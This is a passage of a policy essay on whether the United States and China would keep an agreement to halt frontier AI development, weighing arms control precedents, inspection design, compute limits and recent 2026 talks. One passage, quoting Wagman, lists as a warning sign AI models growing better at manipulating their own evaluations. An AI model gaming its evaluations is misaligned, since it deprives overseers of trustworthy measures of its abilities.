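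The stakes of an AI halt could be high even without a sovereignty claim. Foot and Walter (2013), in *Global norms and major state behaviour*, identify three influences on whether major states follow a norm: how well it fits domestic norms, whether they consider it legitimate, and how they expect it to affect the ranking of the great powers. In their reply to the reviewers, Foot and Walter explain that fit matters most when a norm greatly affects domestic life, while the other two matter more when it doesn't. An AI halt would affect the ranking of the great powers more directly than almost any trade rule. It would also affect business and daily life in both countries, so all three influences could make them less likely to comply.

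The most relevant evidence in these records is how each state behaves when it fears that an agreement will leave it behind in technology. The American tariffs are a clear example. The closest Chinese equivalent would be breaking promises on technology transfer, but this is less well documented. Both are more useful subjects for critics on each side to debate than the soybean trade.

The remaining evidence should separate the two countries very little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks each country is 50 percent likely to be unreliable. The observer judges that an unreliable state is 1.1 times as likely as a reliable one to miss the purchase targets, and 1.5 times as likely to abandon the Spratly statement or to impose the tariffs. If the two Chinese cases are independent, the estimate rises to 62 percent for China and 60 percent for the United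 States.

If unreliable states breach 50 percent of the time and reliable ones 20 percent, as assumed earlier, the forecast risk of breaking an AI agreement rises from 35 percent to about 39 percent for China and 38 percent for the United States. Even these small increases are too large if reliability on trade and territory is only loosely connected with reliability on AI.

Someone who thinks the Spratly case is much more damning might use a ratio of 3 instead of 1.5, which would raise the forecast for China to 43 percent. But the tariffs were a deliberate breach of a written commitment, and the same motive would exist in AI. Giving the tariffs a ratio of 3 as well would put the forecast risk for the United States at 42.5 percent.

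## Are arms control records a better guide?

An AI halt agreement would be much more like arms control than like a promise to buy soybeans or leave a reef alone. Under an arms control or AI halt agreement, each side gives up something it might need for its own security and fears that the other will use the agreement to pull ahead. Much of the forbidden work can also be done in secret. If records from any older field can help predict conduct under an AI halt, arms control records should.

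### A close precedent, with gaps

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares limits on AI with nuclear, biological and environmental treaties. AI resembles nuclear and biological weapons because many experts think it could cause human extinction, and it resembles pollution because restraint costs money. Finke expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they find a technical way to halt each other's AI development.

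AI also resembles nuclear technology in its physical requirements. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training the largest models takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, and chips from very few suppliers. The civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because they could help make a bomb each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A secret AI project might therefore be harder to equip than a secret uranium plant. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power, and accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the comparison.

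Nuclear arms control also differs from an AI halt because governments own their nuclear weapons and can order their armies to stop building them, while private companies develop most of the leading AI systems. The nearest precedent for restricting private companies is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which covers the chemical industry as well as armies. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), American commercial plants above certain thresholds have to file yearly declarations and admit inspectors. But the convention lets chemical companies keep making nearly everything they sell, while an AI halt would stop AI companies' main line of work.

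A missile in its silo also earns nothing, whereas the chips that could train a forbidden model can do profitable work for a hospital or a bank. AI changes much faster than weapons usually do. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. A state that complied with a missile treaty for ten years was mostly resisting the same temptation to cheat each year, but under an AI halt that temptation could be several times larger by the second year.

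### The Soviet Union under three treaties

The Soviet Union's conduct varied so much from one arms treaty to another that no single reputation could have described it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of making drugs. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed tainted meat. American officials formally accused Moscow of a breach in 1984, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992, after the Soviet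 Union had collapsed.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he toured their former sites in 1991. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. With no inspections, the United States couldn't prove that it had stopped, so its restraint did little to reassure Soviet scientists like Alibek.

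The second breach was far easier to see. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward, which made them harder to use for guiding a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the government took it down. A lawful site in the far north would have cost more. Soviet planners can't have hoped to hide a building that size for long, so they presumably thought an excuse would be enough, which it was for six years.

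The third treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, went much better. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction, visited former bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory in each country. The one problem, which emerged in 1990, was that Moscow had earlier transferred some missiles of a banned type to East Germany and other allies without mentioning them in the negotiations.

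Inspections may partly explain why the Soviet Union complied with the INF Treaty but violated the biological convention, which had no inspectors. A change of leader doesn't explain the difference, because the biological programme continued under Mikhail Gorbachev while his government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. But the treaties also differed in what the Soviet Union gained from them. The INF Treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The biological convention brought no such reward, since the Americans had already given up their biological weapons. A government that has decided to comply also has less reason to refuse inspectors, so Soviet good faith may have partly led to the inspections as well as resulted from them, which is another form of the selection effect.

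Later events in Russia fit the same pattern. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. According to American officials, Russia began developing a banned cruise missile within the following decade. They formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and Russia denied it. Russia's interests had also changed, because the treaty barred it from building missiles that neighbours such as China were free to build.

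So a forecaster in 1988 would have made poor predictions from the Soviet Union's average record, and better ones from its record under treaties with similar inspections and rewards. It still seems fair to conclude more generally that the Soviet state was able and willing to hide a programme of tens of thousands of people well enough that nobody could prove it existed for about 17 years. An AI project could involve far fewer people, although its data centres would be harder to disguise than a vaccine plant.

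### Do arms control treaties change conduct?

Three treaties and one state are too few to show whether arms control changes what governments do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) provides more evidence because about 190 states have joined it since 1968. All but five promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

By a simple count, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty looks successful. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Of the states that did join, only North Korea has withdrawn. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

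But the selection effect could produce the same pattern, because states that want nuclear weapons have good reason not to sign. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 earlier statistical studies of the NPT and the spread of nuclear weapons, with mixed results. Their own analysis tried to adjust for how states choose whether to join, including differences in what governments privately wanted. One clue to those preferences is which other treaties a state has joined. After these adjustments, they still found that members were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

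Their two explanations were that the treaty's inspections make cheating riskier by giving members information about one another, and that domestic politics also helps hold governments to what they have signed.

Some doubt that statistics can settle the matter. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether data could ever isolate the treaty's effect. This is difficult because nearly every state has joined, very few have ever tried to build a bomb, and those few differ from the rest in many ways. Coding a handful of cases differently could change the answer. Superpower pressure and alliances also discouraged proliferation in the same decades.

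Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is some evidence that arms treaties do more than record what states had already decided. It is much weaker evidence about the United States and China. The NPT recognises both as nuclear powers, so neither has had to keep the treaty's hardest promise, which is not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### China's export pledges

China has never accepted a negotiated limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. Its longest arms control record covers its exports.

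In the early 1990s China promised the United States that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The two governments soon disagreed over whether the guidelines covered the M-11, a Chinese missile that Pakistan wanted. China maintained that its range was too short, but in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 technology. In 1994 China accepted a clearer test, which covered any missile inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever its advertised range. American officials later concluded that Pakistan had received complete missiles.

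In 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published export rules and a list of controlled goods. After that, American complaints were mostly about parts and materials, and often about private traders. The best known is Li Fangwei, whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 over dealings linked to supplies for Iran's missile programme. China's conduct therefore improved as its promises became more exact, but slowly and incompletely.

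China's nuclear pledges followed a similar course. China joined the NPT in 1992. A few years later, the United States learned that a Chinese state company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets, used in uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that admitted no inspectors. In May 1996, China promised not to help such facilities again. The United States did not impose sanctions because it lacked proof that China's central government had approved the sale. In 1997, China also agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran and dropped a plan to build a uranium conversion plant there.

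China generally kept its promise about Iran but continued to stretch the rules for Pakistan. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members don't normally sell reactors to countries that keep some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors. It later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan anyway, arguing that an older contract covered them, but the United States rejected that argument. Pakistan was China's main partner against India, and in the 1990s China cared less about Iran than about good relations with Washington. So even within nuclear exports, knowing who the customer was helps predict whether China complied.

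The missile promises were political commitments, not treaties, so falling short of them was not a legal breach. The State Department makes the same distinction, using "compliance" for binding agreements and "adherence" for other commitments. It records a "concern" where it suspects misconduct but the facts or the law are uncertain.

China has its own complaint about this period. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Ten years later, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter jets to Taiwan. Beijing called this a breach, while American officials said the promise had depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement. Reports of new missile shipments to Pakistan followed within months. More recently, American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to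 continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A dispute over another issue could easily disrupt an AI agreement in the same way, even if neither side cheated on it.

The export record is also relevant to AI because much of the misconduct involved companies. Beijing either didn't know what they were doing, couldn't stop them or found it convenient not to try. A partner would face the same three possibilities if a Chinese company trained a forbidden model. However, the Chinese state now has much stronger controls over its companies than it had during the episodes of the 1990s.

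### Secret weapons work

The most serious accusations against China concern secret work at home. The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if this is right, it was in breach for several years. China says it never had such a programme, and has never mentioned one in the voluntary annual reports it has filed under the convention since 1989. The State Department says it can't tell whether China ever got rid of the programme. It also has concerns about recent Chinese military research on toxins, but has not called this a violation.

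Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to establish partly because the convention still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created some, and Chinese diplomats have criticised that decision ever since. American officials argued that inspections wouldn't catch determined cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would probably make the same argument about inspections of their models.

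A newer accusation concerns nuclear testing. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Neither has ratified it, and it isn't in force, but both have said they will not test. In February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno claimed that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. Ten months earlier the State Department had said only that it was concerned about China and Russia, citing their lack of openness.

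China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The claim about a pretext had some basis, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The physical evidence is thin. The treaty's monitoring network detected two tiny seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day in question. But the network is built to detect explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and the United States alleges a blast of about 10 tons. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

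A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang reports that this has cut the apparent size of explosions in salt by a factor of up to 70, and that the factor would be about 20 to 40 in rock like that at Lop Nur, China's test site. At a factor of 30, a 300-ton test would look like a 10-ton test.

How much an unproved accusation should count against a state depends on how much it raises the probability that the violation happened. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an unreliable state would conduct a secret test and a 10 percent chance that a reliable one would, and initially puts the chance that China is unreliable at 50 percent. Before hearing the accusation, the observer should put the chance of a test at 35 percent. If the accusation and the seismic data together raise that to 50 percent, the chance that China is unreliable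 rises only to 58 percent. For an observer who trusts American intelligence enough to be 90 percent sure of the test, it should rise to 80 percent. An observer who thinks the United States would have made the accusation in any case shouldn't change the estimate at all.

So the accusation matters a great deal if it is true, but an observer's view of China after hearing it depends mostly on their view of the United States. Earlier US reports give some reason for caution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* quotes one in which the State Department accused Russia of failing to meet the American standard on testing, then added that it didn't know how many such tests, "if any", Russia had conducted. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that in 2020 the State Department criticised China for blocking the monitoring network's access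 to its seismic sensors, which an innocent government would have less reason to do.

Short-notice inspections could resolve such disputes, but members can demand them only once the treaty is in force, and the United States and China are among the nine states that must still ratify it before that can happen. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the two have at least quietly discussed the alleged test and visits to each other's test sites, though Chinese officials denied an American news report that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories.

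### American deadlines and exits

The State Department also assesses U.S. compliance, and in 2025 it found the United States in compliance with every arms agreement it belonged to. When other governments had formally raised concerns that the department considered legitimate, it had reviewed each one and concluded that the United States was in compliance. Washington's critics are unlikely to accept these findings, because the department was judging its own government.

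The United States indisputably failed to destroy its chemical weapons on time. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, until April 2007. The United States, which had declared about 28,000 tonnes, obtained the longest extension the convention permits, to April 2012, but still had about a tenth of its weapons left at that deadline. It destroyed the last of them on 7 July 2023. The State Department's review gives the completion date but omits the deadline.

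Limited capacity and local politics caused most of the delay. People living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky didn't want the army to burn nerve agent and mustard agent next to their homes, and Congress made the army look for other methods. International inspectors watched the work throughout. The convention's members agreed in 2011 to let the work continue under closer reporting, and only Iran voted against. Russia missed the same deadline and finished in 2017, after which Russia and China kept pointing out that the United States was the last declared possessor.

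A state that planned to keep its weapons wouldn't have spent tens of billions of dollars destroying them in front of inspectors. This episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States would cheat on an AI agreement, and better evidence that Washington may promise more than Congress and local communities will let it deliver on time. An AI halt would also have powerful domestic opponents.

The more worrying part of the American record is the list of agreements it has left.

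| Agreement | American exit | Main reason given | The other side's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | June 2002, after six months' notice | Need for defences against states such as North Korea | No Russian breach cited as the reason |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018, with no notice period | Limits too weak and too short | Inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its limits |
| INF Treaty | August 2019, after six months' notice | Russia's forbidden missile | In breach, according to NATO; Russia denied it |
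| Open Skies Treaty | November 2020, after six months' notice | Russian restrictions on observation flights | Disputed |

The three treaties allowed these withdrawals, and an open exit, unlike a secret breach, warns partners. Two of the exits also followed what the United States regarded as Russian violations. Many reliable states would leave an agreement that the other side was breaking.

Russia complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The United States denied this, but about two weeks after the treaty ended it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same family of launcher. The Pentagon said the launchers in Romania were set up differently, which may be true, but the test made Russia's complaint more plausible. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, President Putin called the decision a mistake,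 and in 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons as his response to it. China also objected to the ABM decision, because even a modest missile defence could threaten an arsenal as small as China's was then.

Iran's case should trouble a partner in an AI agreement most. Iran had shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. President Trump restored the sanctions less than two and a half years after they were lifted, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. The Obama administration had never sent the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and American lawyers regarded it as a political commitment, which is a weaker promise. But the United States also left the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

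All four exits took place under presidents who had not negotiated the agreement. If, for illustration, each new administration had a one in four chance of abandoning an AI halt, the halt would have a 56 percent chance of surviving two changes of administration and a 32 percent chance of surviving four, even if no American official ever cheated. China has no equivalent turnover, but its leaders can also change their minds.

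### After New START

The American record is better on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States responded by withholding data and refusing inspections, but stayed within the treaty's limits, according to the State Department.

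New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits for another year. Trump instead called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Two weeks later, an American official said in Washington that he knew of no informal agreement to respect the old limits, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Letting a treaty expire doesn't violate it, but the two largest nuclear arsenals now have no legally binding limits for the first time in decades.

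The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China publicly rejected three-way negotiations. AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that an American official used the same speech to repeat the accusation about nuclear tests and to demand China's participation.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but contains no limits, inspections or dates. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, and Xi's published remarks left out that condition. But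 Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, and that giving them up would be hard for him.

The United States therefore has a long record under inspected limits on its most powerful weapons, and it mostly kept to those limits while they were in force. China has no comparable record. Its cooperation with chemical weapons inspectors comes closest, but China had no large stockpile to give up. This gap isn't evidence that China would cheat. Insurers charge a customer with no claims history about the average premium, and by the same method, a forecast of China's behavior under an inspected AI halt would have to start from how other powerful states have behaved under inspection.

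## How far can the terms of an AI agreement make up for a poor record?

When states ally with past violators, they make up for the poor record by writing more precise treaties and setting up more joint institutions. The United States and China have no record of keeping an agreement like an AI halt, so its terms would have to provide much of the assurance that a good record provides elsewhere.

### What each side would promise

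*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it until someone finds a way to do so safely, which could take decades.

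The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. People could still use existing models.

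Members would also have to keep nearly all their AI chips at monitored sites, and nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips elsewhere. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations. A hidden site with 1,600 of them, worth about $50 million, could do that in about a week, but would still need roughly two years to perform 10^26. The agreement therefore depends heavily on finding hidden chips.

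Finally, members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Without this ban, better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the same limit on operations.

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections could leak secrets. For China, the problem is that a halt would begin while it was behind. *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and worry about a deal that would lock China into second place. Each government could therefore think it was making the larger sacrifice, since the Americans expect their lead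 to grow and the Chinese hope to close it.

### Could anything outweigh a decisive lead?

A common objection to slowing AI down is that the winner of the race would gain an advantage its rivals could never match. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Chatham House, a British think tank, describes this advantage as the key goal of the competition between the two countries.

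If that is right, no state would keep to a halt just to protect its reputation. Suppose a government values its reputation at 10 and a decisive lead at 1,000. A secret project with a 2 percent chance of success would be worth 20, twice what the government stands to lose. A good reputation might also be worth less to the government after the breach. A state needs other states' trust because it wants more agreements with them, and Finke notes that it is uncertain whether a state with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it.

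This argument is as much a reason for caution about a state with a good record as about one with a bad record. In Guzman's model, observers expect even a reputable state to break a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome enough. A spotless record on tariffs and missiles would therefore give little reassurance that a state would resist such a large temptation to break an AI agreement.

But the argument leaves out the danger to the state that cheats. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues, and a government that builds an uncontrollable system would not be spared. Suppose a secret project has a 30 percent chance of producing a lead that the government values at 1,000, for an expected gain of 300. If the project also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that the government values at minus 10,000,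 the expected loss is 500, and the government does better to comply even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If officials think the project adds only 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 100, and the government does better to cheat.

Whether the government complies therefore depends on its own estimate of the danger, which its trade policy would not reveal. Its officials' actions at home would be better evidence. A government that accepts some losses to restrain its own AI companies probably believes the danger is real, while one that only gives speeches about it may not.

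Even a government that feared a shared catastrophe might cheat if it thought its rival was already cheating, because its own project would then add less to the danger, perhaps 1 point instead of 5. Such fear can keep two states to an agreement only while each has reason to think the other is complying.

### When the temptation would peak

A government deciding whether to sign has to consider when the agreement would be weakest, which may be years after signing. At the start, companies on both sides would still have the staff and half-finished models they need to resume quickly, but inspectors would be alert and a banned training run would still need many chips.

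Cheating could become much easier as algorithms improve. Suppose the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would need only about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, barely above the limit. A breach would then need less equipment, take less time and be easier to hide. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part of the draft to enforce.

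Other countries could also add to the pressure to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues think a halt confined to the United States and China would probably let the next closest competitor catch up within a couple of years. A government that saw this happening might break the agreement even if it had no quarrel with its partner.

If a state complies for three years when cheating is difficult, its compliance doesn't show what it would do in the fifth year, when cheating may be easy.

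### What inspectors could find

Surveys of verification methods generally describe large data centres as the easiest part of AI to monitor. Satellites, power records and intelligence agencies can help find the sites without the other side's cooperation, and inspectors can then visit them. Tracking new chips from the factory is also fairly practical. Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder, especially if a government helps to hide them.

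Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. In a nuclear plant, they can measure how far uranium has been enriched, which distinguishes power-station fuel from bomb material. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no such physical trace, so an inspector walking through a data centre can't easily tell a permitted use from a banned one. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant devices that would report how each chip is used, but rivals can't yet rely on them to verify an agreement. Until they can, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

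Research is harder to monitor than chips or data centres because a new algorithm can fit on a laptop or in a researcher's memory. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. These two would probably work better in the United States, where former employees of AI companies often speak to journalists, than in China, where revealing a state secret can mean a long prison sentence. American inspectors would then have to take more on trust than Chinese inspectors would.

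China has its own reason to worry, because it is behind the United States, by about seven months in Finke's estimate. If China cheated undetected for three months and progressed at the usual speed, it would still be four months behind, whereas the same cheating by the United States would extend the American lead to ten months. China therefore has a smaller margin for error and should want faster detection, even though it has usually been more reluctant than the United States to admit foreign inspectors.

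### How detection changes the value of a record

A partner's past matters less when inspectors are likely to catch a breach before the partner benefits from it. In the earlier example, unreliable states break an agreement half the time and reliable ones a fifth of the time, and news of an old trade breach raises the estimated risk of a new breach from 35 to 38 percent. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a banned project, and discovery stops it.

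| Inspections and length of project | Chance that the project escapes discovery | Risk of a successful breach | The same risk after news of the old breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 100% | 35% | 38% |
| Inspections, three-month project | 51% | 18% | 19% |
| Inspections, twelve-month project | 7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

If a banned project takes a year, the old breach hardly matters. An inspected partner known to be unreliable would have only a 3.4 percent chance of getting away with a breach, compared with 20 percent for a reliable partner that nobody inspects. A government would therefore be safer signing a well-inspected agreement with a state that is likely to cheat than an uninspected one with a state it trusts.

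If the project took only three months, an unreliable partner would succeed about 26 percent of the time, which reverses that result. So the same inspections could make a partner's reliability almost irrelevant in the first year of a halt but important again in the fifth, if better algorithms had shortened the work by then.

The table leaves out deterrence, which would lower the risks further because a government that expects to be caught may not try to cheat. Its figures also depend on inspectors being equally likely to catch any state that cheats. A state that has practised deceiving inspectors, or that controls what its citizens can tell them, will escape detection more often. Its record with inspectors therefore stays relevant under an inspected agreement, even when its record on tariffs doesn't.

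Discovering a breach also helps only if somebody acts on it. Under the draft, members could respond with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project. A partner that had only switched its chips to other work could also resume its own training soon after discovering a breach, whereas one that had dismantled its data centres might need many months, and the cheating state could finish its project in that time. It may therefore be safer to monitor chips than to destroy them, although keeping them also makes it easier for both sides to cheat.

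### Leaving without cheating

Inspections can't prevent open withdrawals like the American ones, but other terms can limit the damage. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement. That is shorter than the notice period in about 70 percent of a sample of 86 international agreements, and shorter than the six months' notice the United States gave before it left the ABM and INF treaties.

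Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The period protects members less well from each other. Four months' notice of an American exit would let China restart its own work, but it wouldn't remove a seven-month American lead.

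A longer notice period would protect the partner better, but it could also lead a government to break the agreement instead of withdrawing lawfully. A government that believes it is in immediate danger may not wait a year, and Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

An agreement also needs a way to end once it has served its purpose. The simplest is a fixed date, which is easy to verify, but AI developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. The two governments could instead relax the limits once experts agree that it is safe. That suits the agreement's aim better, but the governments could disagree about whether the experts had been satisfied, and each would then accuse the other of bad faith.

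Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Members could withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances. This would at least make an American president's decision to leave easier to judge, because the agreement would define what counts as a good reason.

### What the two governments have promised so far

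No agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. Their officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but this was a statement of principle with no inspections.

The talks resumed under President Trump. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), China's commerce ministry said that the first dialogue on AI had taken place within the two countries' trade talks.

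At the Washington summit, the two governments turned the proposal into a commitment to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) puts the next round in November, while the White House promised it "by November 2026". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

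On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The new restrictions broke no promise, but they will not have eased Chinese suspicions about American motives.

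Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first description of the promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. If the two armies later disagree about such a drone, both could claim to be keeping the promise.

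Neither government seems to have announced a separate AI meeting in November, and they may count the Shenzhen discussions as the round they had promised. At the same summit, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These promises have so far produced almost no compliance record. Nobody outside the two governments can check whether a human controls their nuclear weapons. Neither government has much reason to hand that control to a machine, so by Guzman's reasoning, keeping the promise reveals very little about a state's reliability.

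### Agreements between states that distrust each other

Commentators disagree about how much such steps can achieve without trust. Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the United States and China can do without it. They don't need to share values, or even a view on how fast AI should advance, but they do need to agree on which warning signs should make both slow down. Her examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own evaluations, and unusual increases in computing power. Perfect verification is impossible, she says, but cheating has to be detectable, and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying.

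Such a pact would be easier to sign than a permanent cap, because it would require little until a warning sign appeared. But it would then require restraint just when a company was close to a breakthrough and had the most to lose by stopping. Several of her warning signs also appear inside a laboratory, where only the company and perhaps its government would see them.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the current talks by the more modest standard of confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that Cold War rivals took to make their conduct more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental war. She points out that the talks aren't arms control, because they restrain nobody's AI development and include no enforcement or verification. A hotline can be useful to two governments that expect the worst of each other,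 because both want to avoid a war that neither intended.

The hotline comparison supports the incident channel, but it doesn't apply to a halt. Both sides gain from a warning that a runaway AI system is attacking computer networks, so they need little trust to send one. A state that holds back its best AI companies gains only if the other side holds back too. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds in its full headline that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. That seems about right, since their governments have agreed to talk but not yet to stop anything.

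Even safety talks can arouse suspicion. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Some people in China fear exactly that and suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets, so the American argument for talks can discourage Beijing from joining them.

### Building a record on AI

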